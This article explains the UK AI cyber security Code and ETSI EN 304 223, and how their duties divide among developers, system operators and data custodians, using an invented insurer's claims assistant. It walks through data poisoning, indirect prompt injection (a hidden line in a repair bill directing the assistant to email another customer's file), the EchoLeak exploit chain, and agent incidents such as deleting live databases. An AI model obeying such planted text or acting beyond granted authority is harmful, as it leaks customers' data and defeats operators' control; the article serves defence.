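# Baseline cyber security requirements for AI: which duties fall on developers and which on system operators

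## What are baseline cyber security requirements for AI, and who has to meet them?

Baseline cyber security requirements for artificial intelligence (AI) are the minimum measures that organisations should take to protect an AI system from attack, whether they build the system, run it or control its data. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), or the UK Code, sets out these requirements. So does ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), a European Standard (EN 304 223) that grew out of the UK Code and follows it almost word for word. ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, is a non-profit organisation and one of three bodies that the European Union recognises as European standards organisations. Both texts are voluntary. Each contains 13 general aims, or principles, and all but one have a line naming the parties with primary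 responsibility.

The division of duties matters because several firms usually contribute to one AI system. The company that trains a model may never see the product that uses it, and the business that runs the product may know little about how the model was trained. If nobody decides which firm secures which part, each can assume that another has done it.

### A minimum for everyone

A baseline sets minimum requirements. ETSI's guide for people who draft standards, *Writing World Class Standards*, describes a standard as the minimum requirements that something must meet to work with other things, satisfy regulations or operate without causing harm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's technical authority on cyber security, gave a similar aim for the AI work in its slides on the *Cyber Security of AI Code of Practice and Technical Standard*: international agreement on "minimum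 security requirements". An organisation that meets the whole European standard has therefore done what ETSI asks of everybody, which may be well short of what a specialist security team could achieve. ETSI also warns in one provision that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after an organisation has applied its controls.

The AI requirements are not a complete security programme either. The UK government treats its Code as an addendum to a separate code for software. In its May 2024 consultation, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*, it also expected organisations to follow its Cyber Governance Code, which sets the baseline for any organisation using digital technology.

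In the same consultation, the government gave evidence that AI lacked a security baseline. The research firm IFF surveyed 350 UK businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it. Of these, 47% had no cyber security practices specific to AI, and another 13% were unsure. When asked whether they expected particular security features from the companies that make AI, 39% said no and a third did not know. The survey is more than two years old and is better evidence about customers than about makers, but customers who don't expect security features are poorly placed to ask suppliers for them.

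### From guidelines to a European standard

The work began with *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the NCSC wrote with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and published on 27 November 2023. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed the guidelines, according to the news release *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*. They cover four stages of a system's life: design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance. They are aimed primarily at the "provider" of an AI system. But the NCSC noted that it was becoming uncommon for a provider to do all the work and a user only to supply inputs and receive outputs, because providers were building other companies' software, data and models into their own products.

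The UK government's draft code of May 2024 named the responsible parties under each of its 12 principles. It drew 123 responses. *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports that 80% of the 116 respondents who answered the question about the government's plan supported a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Some opponents thought a new standard was unnecessary, while others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory at once. The final UK Code, published on 31 January 2025, added a thirteenth principle, on the disposal of data and models, and came with a separate implementation guide.

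ETSI then took over the text, and in April 2025 it announced a technical specification, TS 104 223, with the 13 principles and 72 detailed provisions beneath them (ETSI, 2025). A technical specification needs approval only from the ETSI committee that wrote it, while a European Standard also needs approval from national standards organisations, which then adopt it as a national standard. EN 304 223 went through that procedure between September and December 2025, and ETSI records its adoption on 8 December. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standard. Some acted much sooner; the Estonian version is valid from 31 December 2025, according to the catalogue entry for EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025).

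The UK government committed to aligning its Code with the European standard. In January 2026, the trade association techUK wrote in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that it expected the update soon. The differences between the two texts are small, and the most noticeable is the numbering. Provision 9.2.1 of the UK Code, for example, is provision 5.2.5-2.1 of the European standard.

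### Principles, provisions, "shall" and "should"

ETSI groups the principles under five phases of a system's life. The instructions are in the numbered provisions under each principle, and 57 of the 72 provisions fall in the first two phases.

| Phase | Principles | Provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of AI security threats and risks; 2. Design the AI system for security as well as functionality and performance; 3. Evaluate the threats and manage the risks to the AI system; 4. Enable human responsibility for AI systems | 26 |
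| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect the assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Conduct appropriate testing and evaluation | 31 |
| Secure deployment | 10. Communication and processes associated with End-users and Affected Entities | 5 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain regular security updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 8 |
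| Secure end of life | 13. Ensure proper data and model disposal | 2 |

In the UK Code, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The government expects anyone who seeks to adhere to the Code to meet at least every "shall" provision. ETSI uses the two words in the same way across its standards and bans "must" except in direct quotation. Neither word creates a legal duty here, but an organisation cannot honestly claim to follow the text if it has not met every "shall" provision.

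For example, an organisation shall test an AI system before deploying it, and should use independent testers with relevant skills for security testing. A firm whose own staff do all the testing meets the requirement but does not follow the recommendation. Some provisions contain both "shall" and "should". A firm that works with an outside provider, for instance, shall carry out due diligence on that provider and should ensure that the provider follows the standard. The number of provisions is therefore only a rough count of duties.

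### What the requirements cover

The requirements apply to AI systems intended for use, including those built on deep neural networks, the technique behind generative AI. ETSI and the UK government exempt academics who create and test systems only for research and will not deploy them. Because the exemption refers to academics, a company's experimental prototype does not clearly qualify.

In its call for views, the UK government also limited the work to cyber security risks *to* AI, leaving aside risks that stem *from* AI and wider questions of safety. The work therefore covers a criminal who takes control of a company's AI system and makes it send fraudulent emails, because the system was the first target, but not a criminal who uses a chatbot to write such emails.

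ETSI's provisions mostly concern AI systems, although the title mentions both models and systems. An AI model is the trained mathematical object that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the model together with everything that makes it usable: data, software, prompts (the text that directs the model's response), tools, permissions and the computers it all runs on.

An invented example, which later sections also use, shows the difference between a model and a system. An insurer hires an integrator, a firm that assembles software for other businesses, to build an assistant for its claims staff. The integrator uses a model that a third firm, the model company, hosts on its own servers, rather than training one itself, and connects it to the insurer's files and email. The assistant reads documents that customers send in, such as repair bills and medical letters, summarises them for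 the claims staff and can send email to customers and others. The system includes the model company's model, the connection to the files, the integrator's standing instructions to the model and the permission to send email.

### The attacks particular to AI

ETSI and the UK government say AI needs separate requirements because its risks differ from those of traditional software.

In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data so that the model performs badly or misbehaves in a particular way. Suppose the integrator trained the insurer's model further on old claims. A fraudster who had slipped doctored claims among them could teach the assistant to treat similar claims as routine.

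Prompt injection is an attack on a finished system. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model reads, and the system acts on them as if they came from its owner. The injection is indirect when the attacker hides the instructions in material the system picks up from elsewhere, such as a web page or an attachment, instead of typing them into the system. For example, a claimant could send the insurer a repair bill with a line in white type on a white background, telling the assistant to email another customer's file to an outside address. A person looking at the bill would not notice the line, but the assistant would read it and already has the permission it needs to send the file.

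The other two attacks target the privacy of the training data. In model inversion, an attacker studies a model's outputs to work out sensitive information about the data it was trained on, such as medical details from past claims. In membership inference, the attacker only tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. That alone can be damaging if the data consisted of, say, injury claims.

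ETSI defines data poisoning and model inversion but not indirect prompt injection or membership inference. Both texts mention indirect prompt injection in the introduction, but the provision on analysing threats gives data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference as its examples. The provisions still cover injection, because that list is open-ended and another provision requires AI systems to withstand adversarial attacks in general. However, someone using the numbered provisions as a checklist would not see indirect prompt injection named, even though it is the attack to which the insurer's assistant is most plainly exposed.

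A risk assessment that the government commissioned before the 2024 consultation on the Code found 22 examples of attacks on AI. Only a few were real incidents, and the rest were demonstrations that an attack was possible.

### The five roles

ETSI divides the people and organisations around an AI system into five groups, which it calls stakeholders. The first three have almost all the duties.

*Developers* are businesses or individuals that create or adapt an AI model or system. Their models can be proprietary or open-source. The UK government added "or adapt" to its draft after the consultation to reflect the open-source market, where one party often modifies what another has released. In the example, the model company is a developer, and so is the integrator, because it creates the assistant.

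*System operators* are responsible for embedding or deploying an AI model and system within their infrastructure, or for its ongoing maintenance. ETSI added maintenance to the UK definition. The role also includes businesses that embed or deploy AI for other organisations under contract, so the insurer is a system operator and the integrator can be one too.

*Data custodians* control the permissions and integrity of the data a model or system relies on, or set the policies for how that data is used. The UK draft called them "data controllers", but that term already has a meaning in data protection law, and many respondents objected to it. One system can have several custodians. The insurer is the custodian of its claims files, while someone else may control the data the model company used for training.

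*End-users* are employees or consumers who use the system, like the insurer's claims staff. They appear in the texts mainly as people the other parties must inform and protect, although one provision requires them, among others, to protect sensitive data from unauthorised access.

An organisation can hold more than one of these roles, and it then has the duties of each. ETSI gives the example of a business that creates a model and also deploys it in its own organisation, which makes it both a developer and a system operator. A firm's role depends on what it does with the system, not how it describes itself. The insurer is a system operator and a data custodian, even if it thinks of itself as only a customer of technology companies. If its own engineers later retrained the model, it would become a developer as well.

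*Affected entities* are the fifth group and the least clear. The UK government created it after respondents pointed out that "end-user" left out consumers and technologies that are affected by an AI system without using it. But both texts define affected entities as individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. Read literally, this excludes a customer who has never used the insurer's assistant but whose claim depends on its summary, because the customer is not an end-user and the effect on the claim is direct. The government's explanation suggests a wider reading. The difference matters because developers and system operators should support end-users and affected entities during and after a security incident. If the hidden line in the repair bill caused a customer's file to leak, that customer would need this support most.

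## Why does so much of an AI system's complexity lie outside the model?

In its May 2024 draft, the UK government said it covered whole systems because much of an AI system's complexity "resides out of the model" and the system depends heavily on data. A draft provision on staff training listed tangled data dependencies, many layers of software and intricate configurations as sources of complexity. The government offered no measurements of this complexity. Its claim makes more sense if complexity means the number of separate parts and the number of firms that control them. The claim looks wrong if complexity means difficulty of understanding, because a large language model contains billions of numbers that nobody can read as they would read a program, and no other part of the system is as hard to understand.

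### One request, step by step

When a member of the insurer's claims staff asks the assistant to summarise a new claim, the user interface passes the request to the integrator's program, which searches the insurer's files for relevant documents (a step called retrieval). The program then combines the system prompt (the integrator's standing instructions), the documents and the request into one long text and sends it to the model company. There, the serving software runs the text through the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) to produce more text. If that text is a summary, the interface displays it. If it is a request to use a tool, such as email, the integrator's program carries it out with whatever account and permissions the assistant has.

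The model only turns text into text. It cannot open a file or send an email by itself, so an attacker who wants another customer's file also needs a failure in the system around the model.

| Layer | Who controls it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model company and its data suppliers | An attacker plants harmful examples, or private records leak through the model's answers |
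| Weights | The model company | A thief copies them or an intruder alters them |
| Serving software | The model company | An ordinary software flaw lets an attacker run code on the server or read other customers' requests |
| System prompt | The integrator | It contains a password or a confidential rule, and the model reveals it |
| Document retrieval | The integrator writes the search; the insurer controls the files | The search brings in a document with hidden instructions, or one that the member of staff has no right to see |
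| Tools and permissions | The integrator builds the tools; the insurer grants access | The assistant can send any file to any address, although its job requires far less |
| Identity | The insurer issues accounts; the integrator decides how the assistant uses them | The assistant acts under one powerful account, whoever is asking |
| Logging | Each firm records its own part | No firm has enough of the record to reconstruct an attack |
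| User interface | The integrator | It loads a link or image that carries data out, or does not show staff what the assistant did |

The boundaries between a system's parts are less clear in practice. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter, a small add-on file that adjusts a model, can change the model's behaviour while the original weights stay the same. An attacker can also tamper with the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that a model processes, and a firm that checked only the weights would miss both attacks.

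Identity is easy to overlook because it does not look like an AI problem. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes a separate authorisation system for AI agents, classes seven of 11 documented agent failures as failures of identity or authorisation. In those seven, the agent trusted a message, a document or another agent and did something that no authorised person had requested. The sample is tiny and the classification favours the proposed system, but the remedy does not require retraining a model.

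An organisation's duties also depend on which layers it has taken on. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, written for the UK government, includes a scenario much like the insurer's, in which an organisation builds a chatbot on a public model accessed through an external provider. Some provisions may not apply, depending on whether an organisation develops its own model, adapts someone else's or uses one remotely.

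### From data pipelines to agents

Long before today's chatbots, engineers had noticed that the model was only a small part of an AI system. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google drew a typical system as a tiny box of machine-learning code surrounded by large boxes for data collection, data checking, configuration, serving and monitoring. They suggested that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data in and out of general-purpose packages.

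Sculley and colleagues wrote about technical debt, the extra future work that shortcuts in software create. They were concerned with maintenance rather than attackers, but two of their observations matter for security. First, if one input to a model changes, the influence of all the others can change too. Second, people often connect new systems to a model's output without telling the model's owner, who then cannot warn the people who run those systems.

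In 2015, the outer layers mostly supplied data to a model and passed on its predictions. Many now act on its output. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program whose language model chooses which tools to use and responds to what they return. Agents run commands, change cloud servers and make payments. Many also load tools from other publishers through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, so a system can gain a new outside supplier after its original builder has finished. The paper catalogues 63 agent incidents that met its criteria from 2025 and 136 from the first ten months of 2026. Nobody knows how many agents were running in either period, so the increase does not show that each agent became more dangerous.

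### Where researchers find flaws

Public databases of software vulnerabilities provide one test of the government's claim. In *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected and hand-labelled 529 vulnerabilities from 77 open-source projects. They placed 50.3% in the application layer (which connects models to users and other systems), 42.7% in the model layer and about 7% in the data layer.

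Despite its name, the "model layer" here covers the software for training, running and monitoring models, not the weights. Logging and operations tools alone accounted for 124 of the vulnerabilities. Across all layers, 81.5% of the vulnerabilities were of traditional kinds, such as faulty access control.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues also examined 63,243 language-model services exposed to the internet and found that 45.6% had at least one publicly known vulnerability that an attacker could exploit remotely. A developer can publish a fix, but whoever runs the software has to install it.

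In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) examined whether attacks need the model at all. Five researchers reviewed 2,888 vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used with language models, and found only 41 in which the attack depended on something the model did. These 41 were unusually serious, with 51.2% rated critical. In 20 of them, the surrounding software executed code or an expression that the model had generated. Ma and colleagues could match the flaws to repairs in the components' own code, so programmers could block even attacks that needed the model by changing the software around it.

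Other flaws become dangerous in combination. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, took 295 security advisories from the software platform GitHub and labelled a random sample of 100 from those that affected language-model packages or their usual supporting software. They used the risk categories of OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, and an advisory could fall under several. Supply-chain risks appeared in 44, excessive agency (more freedom or permission than a task needs) in 20 and prompt injection in 18. Ten involved both prompt injection and excessive agency. The insurer's assistant has the same combination, because a stranger can put text in front of the model and the system has the authority to act on it.

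All three samples consist of flaws in open-source software, so they naturally point to software. Easily fooled models and poisoned datasets rarely get an entry with a version number and a patch. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, ran into this problem with a much larger collection of 6,639 labelled records. They could not estimate how many cases of data and model poisoning their method missed, and left the ranking of that risk to an expert vote. Their automatic labels were also unreliable for some categories, with the share of records that belonged in their assigned category ranging from 13% to 93%. The vulnerability studies are good evidence that the outer layers contain many exploitable flaws, but they cannot be used to estimate what share of the total risk lies in those layers.

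### Attacks that researchers show and harm that people suffer

Incident catalogues, which cover events as well as flaws, show a different pattern. Of the 199 incidents that Wang, Alam and colleagues classified, 89 were attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products, and 76 of those were prompt injection. Another 72 caused harm in ordinary use. Of these, only two were prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker. The most common causes were acting on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy, and authority that nobody had limited or checked.

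To test whether the reported causes were the real ones, Wang, Alam and colleagues rebuilt 96 incidents offline in 108 versions and ran five models in each. Nearly every version had a matched control without the reported hazard. For example, a program's tests used a live database in one version and a temporary one in its control. The models caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. Because the same models ran in both conditions, this is better evidence that the model's surroundings matter than any count of incidents.

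Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, found a similar gap between demonstration and harm in 487 records. Actual harm occurred in two of the 199 vulnerabilities that researchers had disclosed to vendors, and in 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker. They warn against reading these shares as failure rates, since they depend on what people choose to report. A deleted database is hard to miss, but data theft may go unnoticed. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) adds that no standard yet exists for reporting security incidents involving agents.

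Baseline security requirements are mainly meant to stop attackers, but narrow permissions limit the damage from both attacks and accidents. If the insurer's assistant cannot send claims files to outside addresses, neither a fraudster nor a misunderstood request can make it do so.

### EchoLeak: several safeguards fail together

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security discovered EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using an organisation's emails and files. The paper *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past one safeguard after another.

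An outsider sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like normal business correspondence. Microsoft's filter for injected prompts missed them. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, retrieval put the email into the same prompt as internal material. The model followed the instructions and placed confidential details inside a web address in its answer. A second filter, meant to remove external links, did not recognise this link's format. The interface then tried to load the address as an image, without anyone clicking it. A browser rule blocked unknown sites, but the request went through a Microsoft service that the rule allowed, so the data could reach the attacker.

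Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft reported no known attacks on customers, so Kumar and colleagues record EchoLeak as a demonstrated capability rather than realised harm.

Only Microsoft could change the filters, the interface and the trusted service. It fixed the hosted product in May 2025 without customers having to do anything. The changes Reddy and Gujral describe include removing such links and images from incoming external content and adding an option to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some settings. Neither required a new model. Customers could not fix Copilot, but they decided which files each employee could open. Copilot could read the same files, so those decisions limited what an attacker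 could steal.

This case was fairly easy to coordinate because one company controlled nearly every layer that failed. With the insurer's assistant, the model company would have to make the model more resistant, the integrator to repair the filters and the interface, and the insurer to restrict access to its files. If a researcher reported the flaw only to the model company, the firms responsible for most of the repairs might not hear about it.

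### Can a better model solve prompt injection?

One step of EchoLeak did depend on the model, which treated a stranger's email as instructions. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully remove this weakness. The argument starts from SQL injection, an older attack that developers can prevent.

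SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into something like a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and leave slots for data. The database never treats the contents of a slot as a command.

A language model has no such slots, so the integrator's instructions and the claimant's repair bill reach it as one text, and it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all of it. Developers can train a model to give priority to its instructions, put markers around untrusted text or try to detect attacks. David C regards these measures as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not inherently make one. The model is an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into using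 its authority on the outsider's behalf.

David C advises designing the system to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. The article recommends that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a claimant's bill, the insurer's assistant could then do only what the claimant could, so it would have no access to another customer's file. This would be less convenient for the insurer, since sending an email would need a separate step. If the insurer could not tolerate the remaining risk, a language model might be unsuitable.

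Tests since then show that models differ a great deal in their resistance to prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger, advantages that a real attacker would often lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the figures as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single-turn attack.

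A low success rate per attempt can still be a problem if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.5%, 200 attempts would give a 63% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because some targets are easier than others, so the formula can overstate the danger.

Figures that VentureBeat took from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate this. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The formula would make at least one success in 200 attempts almost certain, but the actual rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed, even without additional safeguards. The settings differed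 in more than one way, so the comparison does not isolate a single cause, but a buyer who knows only the model's name cannot tell which result to expect.

Newer models have improved on some tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But upgrading does not guarantee better protection. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents, 19.6% of attack runs succeeded on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano.

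Resistance to hidden text also does not protect a system against a malicious tool. In the replications by Wang, Alam and colleagues, the five models caused harm in 0% to 28% of runs with an untrusted instruction, and in 49% to 73% of runs with an untrusted component, such as a package that someone had changed after approval. None of the five caused harm when the system had a defence outside the model, either user confirmation or software that tracked where data flowed. These results support David C's design advice, even if future models are harder to fool than he expects.

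### What each party can see and repair

The model company can train its model to resist prompt injection, but it may not know that the insurer's assistant reads documents from strangers and can send email. The insurer knows both and can revoke the email permission in minutes, but it cannot inspect the training data or change the weights. The integrator can rewrite the system prompt and the tools, but it depends on the model company for the model and on the insurer for access to files.

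When one party controls a layer, as the model company controls the weights, a standard can assign the duty for that layer to that party. Retrieval, identity and logging are harder to assign because each needs work from at least two firms. For instance, the integrator can make the assistant respect each employee's access rights, but this achieves little if the insurer has given every employee access to every claim. The firms also need information from each other. The insurer cannot sensibly decide whether to allow outgoing email without knowing how often attacks on the assistant succeed, and the model company's test results will not show this if it tested the model in a different kind of system.

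## How is each principle assigned to a named responsible party?

The European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), assigns duties at two levels, the principle and the provision. Every principle except one has a line under its title that begins "Primarily applies to" and lists one or more roles. In the provisions that follow, the grammatical subject is normally the party that has to act, as in "Developers shall" or "System Operators should".

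The lines naming the responsible parties do little on their own to separate developers' duties from system operators', because 11 of the 12 list both. The exception is Principle 8, on documentation, which lists only developers. ETSI describes the listed parties as "primarily responsible" for implementing a principle but does not explain what responsibility, if any, the unlisted parties have.

The provisions are more precise, and only they contain the words "shall" and "should". ETSI gives no rule for when the line and the provision conflict. An organisation is safer following the provision, because it contains the requirement.

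### The 72 provisions by party

ETSI does not publish a count of provisions by party, so the totals below come from sorting the provisions by grammatical subject. If a provision contains both "shall" and "should", the table classifies it by its main instruction.

| Who has to act | Provisions | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers alone | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| System operators alone | 11 | 8 | 3 |
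| Developers and system operators, with the same task | 28 | 20 | 8 |
| Developers and system operators, each with a different part | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Organisations in general | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Data custodians | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **72** | **49** | **23** |

Four of the 28 joint provisions also bind data custodians. Five other provisions divide duties between parties. Under one, for example, developers supply security updates and system operators deliver them to end-users.

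Assigning some provisions to a party required judgement. Four have no actor as their subject, such as "AI security training shall be tailored" to the roles of staff, so the table groups them with the provisions around them. Another requires system operators to test a system before deployment "with support from Developers". The table counts this as a divided duty, but readers who consider the support incidental would count 12 provisions for system operators alone and four divided ones.

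Almost twice as many provisions apply to developers alone as to system operators alone, but half of those for developers are recommendations. Counting only requirements, developers have ten and system operators have eight. These counts don't measure the work involved. Designing a system to withstand attacks may take a team months, while publishing a cryptographic hash (a short code that lets a recipient check that nobody has altered a file) takes minutes, yet each counts as one provision.

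Because so many provisions are joint, every firm has to read most of the standard. In the insurer example, the model company is a developer with up to 59 provisions to consider: the developers' 20, the 28 joint ones, its part of the five divided ones and the six for organisations in general. The insurer has up to 51 as both a system operator and the custodian of its claims files. The integrator has up to 70 if it is both a developer and a system operator. The real numbers would be lower because some provisions apply only under certain conditions, such as when a firm offers others access to a model through a programming interface. But a firm that looked only for duties assigned solely to its role would miss most of what it has to do.

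### Where the lines and the provisions disagree

The next table lists each line with the provisions under it. "Joint" means developers and system operators have the same task, and "divided" means each has a different part.

| Principle | "Primarily applies to" | Who has to act in the provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Awareness | System operators, developers, data custodians | Organisations (5) |
| 2. Design | System operators, developers | Joint (5), data custodians (2), developers (1), organisations (1) |
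| 3. Threats and risks | Developers, system operators | Joint (3), system operators (2), developers (1), divided (1) |
| 4. Human responsibility | Developers, system operators | Joint (3), developers (2) |
| 5. Assets | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Joint (4), system operators (2), developers (1) |
| 6. Infrastructure | Developers, system operators | Joint (4), developers (2) |
| 7. Supply chain | Developers, system operators, data custodians | Joint (3), system operators (3) |
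| 8. Documentation | Developers | Developers (6) |
| 9. Testing | Developers, system operators | Developers (4), joint (1), divided (1) |
| 10. Communication | No line | System operators (2), divided (2), joint (1) |
| 11. Updates | Developers, system operators | Developers (3), divided (1) |
| 12. Monitoring | Developers, system operators | System operators (2), joint (2) |
| 13. Disposal | Developers, system operators | Joint (2) |

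The assignment works least well for data custodians, who are listed under Principle 7, on the supply chain, though none of its six provisions mentions them. ETSI may have had data suppliers in mind, since a dataset can carry an attack just as a software component can, but the provisions deal with software, models and components.

Principle 2 contains the opposite mistake. Its line omits data custodians, but one of its provisions requires them to ensure that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data and the controls on that data. This is the only provision in the standard that gives data custodians a task of their own. The other provision in the count entitles a custodian inside a developer's organisation to take part in discussions about what data a system needs. A data manager at the insurer who used the lines to decide which principles to read would miss the task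 in Principle 2 and read Principle 7 unnecessarily.

ETSI says it indicates the responsible parties for each principle, but Principle 10, on communication with end-users and affected entities, has a note about testing in place of the line naming them. The omission does little harm because all of the principle's five provisions make clear who must act, and system operators have a part in every one.

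The line listing the parties responsible for Principle 5 omits end-users, although the principle contains the only "shall" provision that binds them, on protecting sensitive data. The insurer can enforce this duty on its claims staff because it employs them. A consumer using a chatbot at home has probably never heard of the standard and will never claim to follow it, so the provision has no practical effect there.

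The provisions of Principle 1 apply to "organizations", and one of them requires training "developers" in secure coding. The lower-case word here means programmers, not the role that ETSI defines. A system operator that employs programmers therefore has to train them, even if it has never created or adapted an AI system.

A different problem is that some joint provisions do not make clear which firm must act. Four of them place the duty on whichever developer or system operator does a particular thing, such as using an external component. Three others use "and/or", including one that requires "Developers and/or System Operators" to build and maintain technical measures for human oversight where oversight is meant to reduce a risk. If the insurer relies on its claims staff to catch bad emails, either the insurer or the integrator could satisfy this provision, and each could reasonably expect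 the other to do it. An auditor who found no such measures could not tell from the text which firm had failed.

### How the consultation moved duties

The UK government's May 2024 draft proposed four roles: developers, system operators, data controllers and end-users. According to the government's response, 109 people and organisations answered a question about these roles, of whom 62% agreed with the approach, 29% disagreed and 8% did not know. Support for each principle was higher, between 83% and 90%. Both supporters and opponents of the four roles most often asked for more roles, and the government added one, affected entities.

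Of 107 respondents, 45% thought the draft gave each role enough detail, 32% thought it did not and 23% did not know. The government put the extra detail in the separate implementation guide because it did not want the Code to be prescriptive.

The government extended Principle 2 to developers after respondents said it should not apply only to system operators. This made developers responsible for the assessment that comes before a decision to create an AI system. The European standard assigns this duty to "a System Operator and/or Developer", so adding developers also made it less clear who is responsible.

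By contrast, the government added system operators to the parties named as responsible for Principle 9, on testing, explaining that many of the principle's requirements fell to them. That reason is hard to reconcile with the final text, in which four of the six provisions apply only to developers. It may fit the draft better, since the government cut four testing provisions to two in the same revision.

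The draft also expected developers to justify using poorly documented or insecure components, but the final text gives this duty to system operators. The government does not discuss this change in its response, and says only that it merged two provisions "for simplicity and to avoid repetition". As a result, the insurer may have to justify using a component that the integrator chose.

After the consultation, the government made some duties clearer by writing separate instructions for developers and system operators in four of the five divided provisions. These four cover unresolved threats, the use of people's data, guidance for end-users, and security updates. For instance, the draft had a single recommendation on guidance for end-users. The final version requires system operators to provide this guidance and outside developers to supply the necessary information.

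Respondents also influenced the strength of duties. The government made the guidance for end-users a requirement, but it left the sharing of design documentation with system operators as a recommendation because some developers might find it complex. That helps to explain why so many of the developers' provisions use "should". The government also reported that it had raised the provision on continuously monitoring a system's infrastructure to a "shall", but the European standard has "should", so that change seems to have been lost.

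### From an organisation to a person

Even a clear provision usually names an organisation rather than the people inside it who must do the work. ETSI notes that senior leaders have responsibilities for protecting staff and infrastructure, but it does not assign any provision to a specific job role.

A later specification, ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), is stricter about this. An organisation that uses its auditing method must assign named owners to each AI system it assesses and record who they are. The owners must have the authority to allocate resources and to accept or reduce risks.

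A responsibility matrix is a simple way to assign each provision to a named person. The one below covers four provisions for the insurer's assistant and separates the people who do the work from the person who is accountable for it. The job titles are invented, and a real matrix would name people.

| Provision | Who does the work | Who answers for it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the system only the permissions it needs (joint) | The integrator's engineers list the permissions; the insurer's IT administrators grant them | The integrator's head of engineering for the list; the insurer's claims director for the grants | A reason and a risk assessment for each permission, with a dated copy of the actual settings |
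| Maintain technical measures for human oversight ("and/or") | The integrator's engineers build a step in which staff approve each outgoing email | The insurer's claims director, under a term in the contract | The contract term, and a test in which the assistant fails to send an unapproved email |
| Pass on threats that developers cannot resolve (divided) | The model company tells the integrator, which tells the insurer, which tells its claims staff | The head of security at each firm | Dated notices, and the insurer's revised threat analysis |
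| Log system and user actions (system operators) | The integrator's program writes the log; the insurer's security team stores it | The insurer's head of security | A log that traces one email from the request to its delivery |

To fill in the matrix, the firms have to settle questions that ETSI leaves open. They assign the oversight measures by contract, because the provision would allow either firm to own them. The warning about unresolved threats has to pass between firms twice before it reaches the claims staff, whereas ETSI describes a single step from developer to system operator. The firms also have to decide whether the integrator, which may itself be a system operator, must keep its own log.

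A named person can still have a conflict of interest. The claims director in this example answers for the email permission but probably also has targets for settling claims quickly, and an approval step slows the staff down, so somebody else needs to check the director's decisions.

### Four kinds of responsibility for risk

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice deals with this problem inside a single company. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a very large scale. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that companies that choose to sign the code agree, under Measure 8.1, to define responsibilities for managing these risks across all levels of the organisation.

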